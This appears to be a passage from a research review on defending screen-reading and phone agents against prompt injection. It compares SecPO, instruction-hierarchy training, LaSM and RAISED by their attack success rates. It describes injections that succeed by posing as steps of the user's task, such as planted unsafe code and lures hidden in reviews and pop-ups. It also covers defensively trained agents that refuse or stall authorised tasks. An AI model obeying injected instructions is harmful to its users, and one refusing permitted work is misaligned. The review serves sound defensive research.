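Here *P*<sub>new</sub> is the probability that the model in training gives the answer *y*, and *P*<sub>old</sub> is the same probability for the original model. Training lowers the loss by making *r* higher for the good answer than for the bad one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much the comparison with the original model counts. Ordinary DPO would use the injected input for both models.

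The team also trained on stronger attacks. While they trained an 8B Llama model, an AI attacker made 240 attempts per example to find an effective injection. Repeating this for a larger model would have taken a lot of compute, so the team reused the resulting attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B.

Both changes made adaptive attacks less successful. With Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that uses DPO and simple attacks, a fixed set of text attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B 2.9% of the time. When an adaptive attacker had 800 attempts per task, the rate was 93.7%. Training on the stronger attacks lowered it to 60.9%, and adding the new objective lowered it to 13.3%. The jump from 2.9% to 93.7% is a good reason to reject any mitigation tested only on fixed attacks.

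After training, the 8B Llama model ended up at 12.3% under the same adaptive attack, close to the 27B Qwen model's result, so the larger model had no visible advantage. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models come from different families and the training attacks had been developed against Llama.

Chen and colleagues then tested Qwen3.6-27B with the adaptive visual attack from *Repeat-After-Me*:

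| Attacker's goal | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal private data | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Call a particular tool | 96% | 77% | 0% |
| Overwrite an agent's settings file | 80% | 92% | 0% |

Accuracy on ordinary questions about document images fell from 96.0% to 95.2%. The training contained no visual attacks, so its transfer to them surprised the team.

### What the zeros can and cannot show

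Each goal in *Repeat-After-Me* has 100 tasks. With no successes on any of them, the attack could probably break no more than about 3% of similar tasks (the 95% upper limit), even with 1,600 attempts at each. That is far below 77% to 100%, and chance can't explain the difference.

The number of distinct tasks matters much more than the number of attempts, because attempts on one task are mostly revisions of the same text, aimed at the same image and the same user request. If one fails because the model ignores instructions in that image, the next will probably fail for the same reason. The 480,000 failed attempts across the three goals therefore can't all be treated as independent. Doing so would put the success rate below 0.001%, which would appear to meet the target. The tasks also overlap, because two of the goals use the same set of document images.

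The zero success rates also apply to only one method of attack. On text, where the team tried several methods, adaptive attackers still succeeded on up to 13.3% of tasks. In a separate test with 1,838 more realistic agent tasks, fixed attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time, and 12.3% when the injected instruction was close to the user's own task.

The attacks that still worked often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a file in a software project listed an unsafe piece of code as a requirement, and the model wrote that code along with the repair the user wanted. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong. This matters for phone agents because Guo and colleagues' lures work in a similar way, by looking like routine guidance. SecPO's result on images therefore provides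 little evidence about whether it would stop those lures.

### When text training carried over only in part

Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, found much weaker transfer from text to images. They trained the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B to follow an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority between sources of instructions. Each of the 7,192 training examples paired a system rule, such as a required number of paragraphs, with a user request. Half of the requests conflicted with the rule. An automatic checker rewarded the model for doing what the user asked when possible and for following the rule when the two conflicted.

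The team trained separate copies of the model with the user's request as text, as a picture of text, or as a mixture. They then tested whether harmful requests in images could get past safety rules. Some requests were printed plainly in the image, some were split between image and text so that the model had to piece them together, and some were both split and mirrored.

| Model and training | Printed | Split | Mirrored |
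|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, safety rules only | 13.8% | 27.0% | 21.6% |
| 4B, text training | 9.8% | 11.2% | 29.2% |
| 4B, image training | 8.5% | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| 4B, mixed training | 0.0% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 8B, safety rules only | 0.0% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| 8B, text training | 0.0% | 5.4% | 17.6% |
| 8B, image training | 0.0% | 4.2% | 19.3% |
| 8B, mixed training | 0.0% | 4.4% | 15.3% |

The figures are attack success rates, meaning the share of answers that an AI judge scored as fully complying with the harmful request. The judge agreed with human annotators 80% of the time. For mirrored requests, the rates cover only the images that the model decoded.

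Text training helped with split requests at both sizes but seemed to make mirrored ones more successful. Mixed training was the best choice for the 4B model. The best choice for the 8B model is less clear, because image training did about as well as mixed training on split requests, and every kind of training did worse than rules alone on mirrored ones. After training, the 8B model could read many more of the mirrored images, so some of the added failures may come from harder images that it couldn't read before.

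Split requests still succeeded against the 4B model 22.6% of the time after it was trained only on image requests that agreed with the rules, compared with 5.4% after mixed training. More images were not enough, and the model apparently also needed training on requests that conflicted with the rules.

With safety rules alone, the 8B model's rate on split requests was 16 points below the 4B model's. After mixed training the gap was 1 point, which could easily be chance. The trained 4B model also did clearly better on these requests than the untrained 8B model. These results are consistent with much of the original gap coming from differences in training rather than size, although they concern jailbreaks and not visual injection.

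This difference in the problem probably explains most of the conflict with SecPO. Chen and colleagues label the whole image as untrusted, so the model can simply learn to ignore any instructions from that source, whether text or pixels. Sansoterra and colleagues tell the model to treat instructions in an image as the user's own. It must obey them unless they break a higher rule, so it has to work out what they say and whether they are allowed. Their attacks also include puzzles that the text training never covered. Other differences may contribute, such as the larger model in the SecPO test and the strength of its training attacks.

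Treating text in images as the user's words would be risky for a phone agent. In the battery-life example, adding the product to the cart breaks no safety rule, so a model with this training might take the stranger's review as a legitimate request. The finding that training on conflicts in both text and images can help is useful for visual injection, but the model would have to learn that the screen has less authority than the user.

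The training also made the 8B model worse at some other tasks. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 81.5% to 79.1% after mixed training and to 76.0% after text training. It also refused more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with its success rate on them falling from 91.2% to 87.2% after mixed training and to 77.6% after text training. Its general performance on images barely changed.

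### Rescaling a model's layers

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LaSM*, tried to improve resistance without retraining the model. When the model runs, their method multiplies the weights in some layers by a number slightly above 1. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the number is 1.1 and the layers are 7 to 18, out of 28.

The researchers first looked for layers where the model's attention differed most between right and wrong responses to a pop-up. These were layers 21 to 26, but amplifying them made the model worse. They then started with all the layers and narrowed the range from both ends, keeping the changes that made the model close more pop-ups. This search led to the middle layers.

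The main test used 200 screenshots with 12 styles of pop-up, making 2,400 images. Qwen2-VL-7B with the rescaled layers responded correctly 74.8% of the time when the pop-up was unrelated to the user's request and 61.1% of the time when it was related. Adding a prompt that told the model to close the page if nothing was useful raised the average to 99.3%.

The only correct response in this test was to close the pop-up. A model that closed every dialog would score 100%, even if doing so prevented it from ever logging in. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, so the scores don't show what would happen if an attacker adapted the pop-ups to the rescaled model.

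The multiplier needs careful tuning. In a separate test, Qwen2-VL-7B closed 29% of pop-ups with a multiplier of 1.05, 95% with 1.10 and 16% with 1.30. A LLaVA model did best at 1.20. Applying the method across a model family would probably require a new search at each size, since the number of layers also changes.

Yan and colleagues also tested multi-step phone tasks, using OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, a model built to operate screens. They chose 224 tasks (687 steps in total) that the model could complete without error and inserted one pop-up into each. Task success rose from 18.75% without the method to 30.36% with it.

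The team's own figures suggest a larger loss in normal performance than the negligible one it describes. The reported success rate per step fell only from 80.0% to 78.7%, but this combines the 687 clean steps with the 224 pop-up steps. The model became much better at closing pop-ups (42%, up from 20%), which hides a loss on the clean steps. Excluding the pop-up steps leaves about 623 correct clean steps out of 687, or 91%, compared with nearly 100% before. Two other sets of tests, with the pop-up in different positions, give almost the same result.

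Some loss was likely, since the team had selected tasks that the original model got right. But a 9% error rate per step would be serious in ordinary use. If errors were independent and the agent couldn't recover, it would finish only about 15% of 20-step tasks. The error rate also helps explain a gap discussed in the *LaSM* supplement: the model closed 42% of the pop-ups but completed only 30% of the tasks.

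Yan and colleagues compared their method with preference training meant to teach a model to avoid malicious pop-ups. After the preference training, Qwen2-VL-7B closed only 15.9% of pop-ups on average, and almost none of those related to the user's request. The team suggests that the training backfired by making the model more inclined to pursue the task. When a pop-up seemed relevant, the model treated the confirm button as the next step.

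SecPO is also a form of preference training, so this failure doesn't rule out the approach. It shows that the choice of training examples and objective matters, and that better task-following can increase vulnerability to lures that resemble the task. A mitigation therefore needs testing on attacks that closely match the user's request.

### Obeying genuine prompts

Training a model to resist injected instructions can also make it too cautious. *RAISED* describes agents that began an authorised task correctly but stopped when the next step depended on guidance from a tool's output. In one example, a user asked for a password change and told the agent to complete it without further help. The original model found the verification code through its tools and finished the job, but a model with defensive training stopped and asked the user for the code.

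A phone agent faces the same situation whenever an app asks it to enter a code from a message. Attack success rates alone would make the overcautious model look safer, because an agent that stops early meets fewer attacks. *RAISED* therefore also measures how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack.

In the paper's own method, the original model invents tasks that require following legitimate guidance, solves them, and writes injections for them. A copy then learns to reproduce the original's word-by-word probabilities on the clean version of each task, even when the copy's input contains an injection. With Google's Gemma model on the AgentDojo benchmark, this cut attack success from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered normal task success by 1 point. An earlier preference-trained defence was equally resistant but lowered normal task success by 7 points. The tests used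 fixed text attacks, so they don't show that the method would withstand an adaptive attack or work on screenshots.

Chen and colleagues found no such loss with SecPO on AgentDyn, a set of 60 agent tasks in which the right action often depends on information from tools. The model completed 71.7% of the tasks both before and after training. They report that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 83.3%, and that unnecessary refusals contributed substantially to Opus 5's lower score. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 could be chance with so few tasks, but it shows why developers should publish task success alongside resistance.

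For screenshots, a fair test would use pairs of screens with the same message. An app's real loading notice should make the agent wait, but a review containing the same words should not. Counting a pair only when the agent gets both screens right would give no credit to a model that obeys or ignores every message. Neither SecPO nor *LaSM* reports a test like this. Yan and colleagues say that their rescaled model still handled genuine confirmation dialogs, but they give no separate figures for them. They think that telling genuine pop-ups from malicious ones depends mainly on the underlying model's understanding, in which case a larger model could help.

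### What the tests leave out

| Method | Several sizes of one family? | Mild lures in posts or reviews, as in Guo and colleagues' benchmark? | Multi-step tasks? | Adaptive visual attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecPO | No, one Llama and one Qwen model | No | Yes, with injections in text | Yes |
| Instruction-hierarchy training | Yes, Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B | No | Yes, web tasks with harmful user requests, 8B only | No |
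| *LaSM* | Qwen2-VL 2B and 7B, but not to study size | No, only pop-ups | Yes, phone tasks with one pop-up each | No |
| *RAISED* | Main tests used one Gemma and one Nemotron model | No | Yes, with injections in text | No |

In the web-agent test of instruction-hierarchy training, attack success fell from 23.2% with safety rules alone to 18.0% after mixed training. The published rates are all multiples of 0.4%, which suggests about 250 tasks. If so, the 5-point drop could be due to chance. The agent also completed only 24% of harmless tasks, so it probably failed at some of the harmful ones because it wasn't capable enough to complete them.

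SecPO comes closest to meeting these requirements, but it assumes that the trusted and untrusted parts of the agent's input are already labelled. A phone screenshot mixes the app's own buttons with strangers' posts. Labelling the whole image untrusted might teach the agent to ignore login dialogs, while labelling it trusted would leave the agent exposed to instructions planted in a review. According to Chen and colleagues, it remains an open problem how to get a model to follow instructions in untrusted data only when they are consistent with the user's request.

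The app can identify which text came from other users, but the screenshot doesn't record this. Guo and colleagues suggest that stronger defences could use the app's information about which areas an attacker can control. If the app passed this information to the agent along with the image, the model would not have to infer who wrote each piece of text, and training like SecPO's could target only the parts of the screen that other users can write on.
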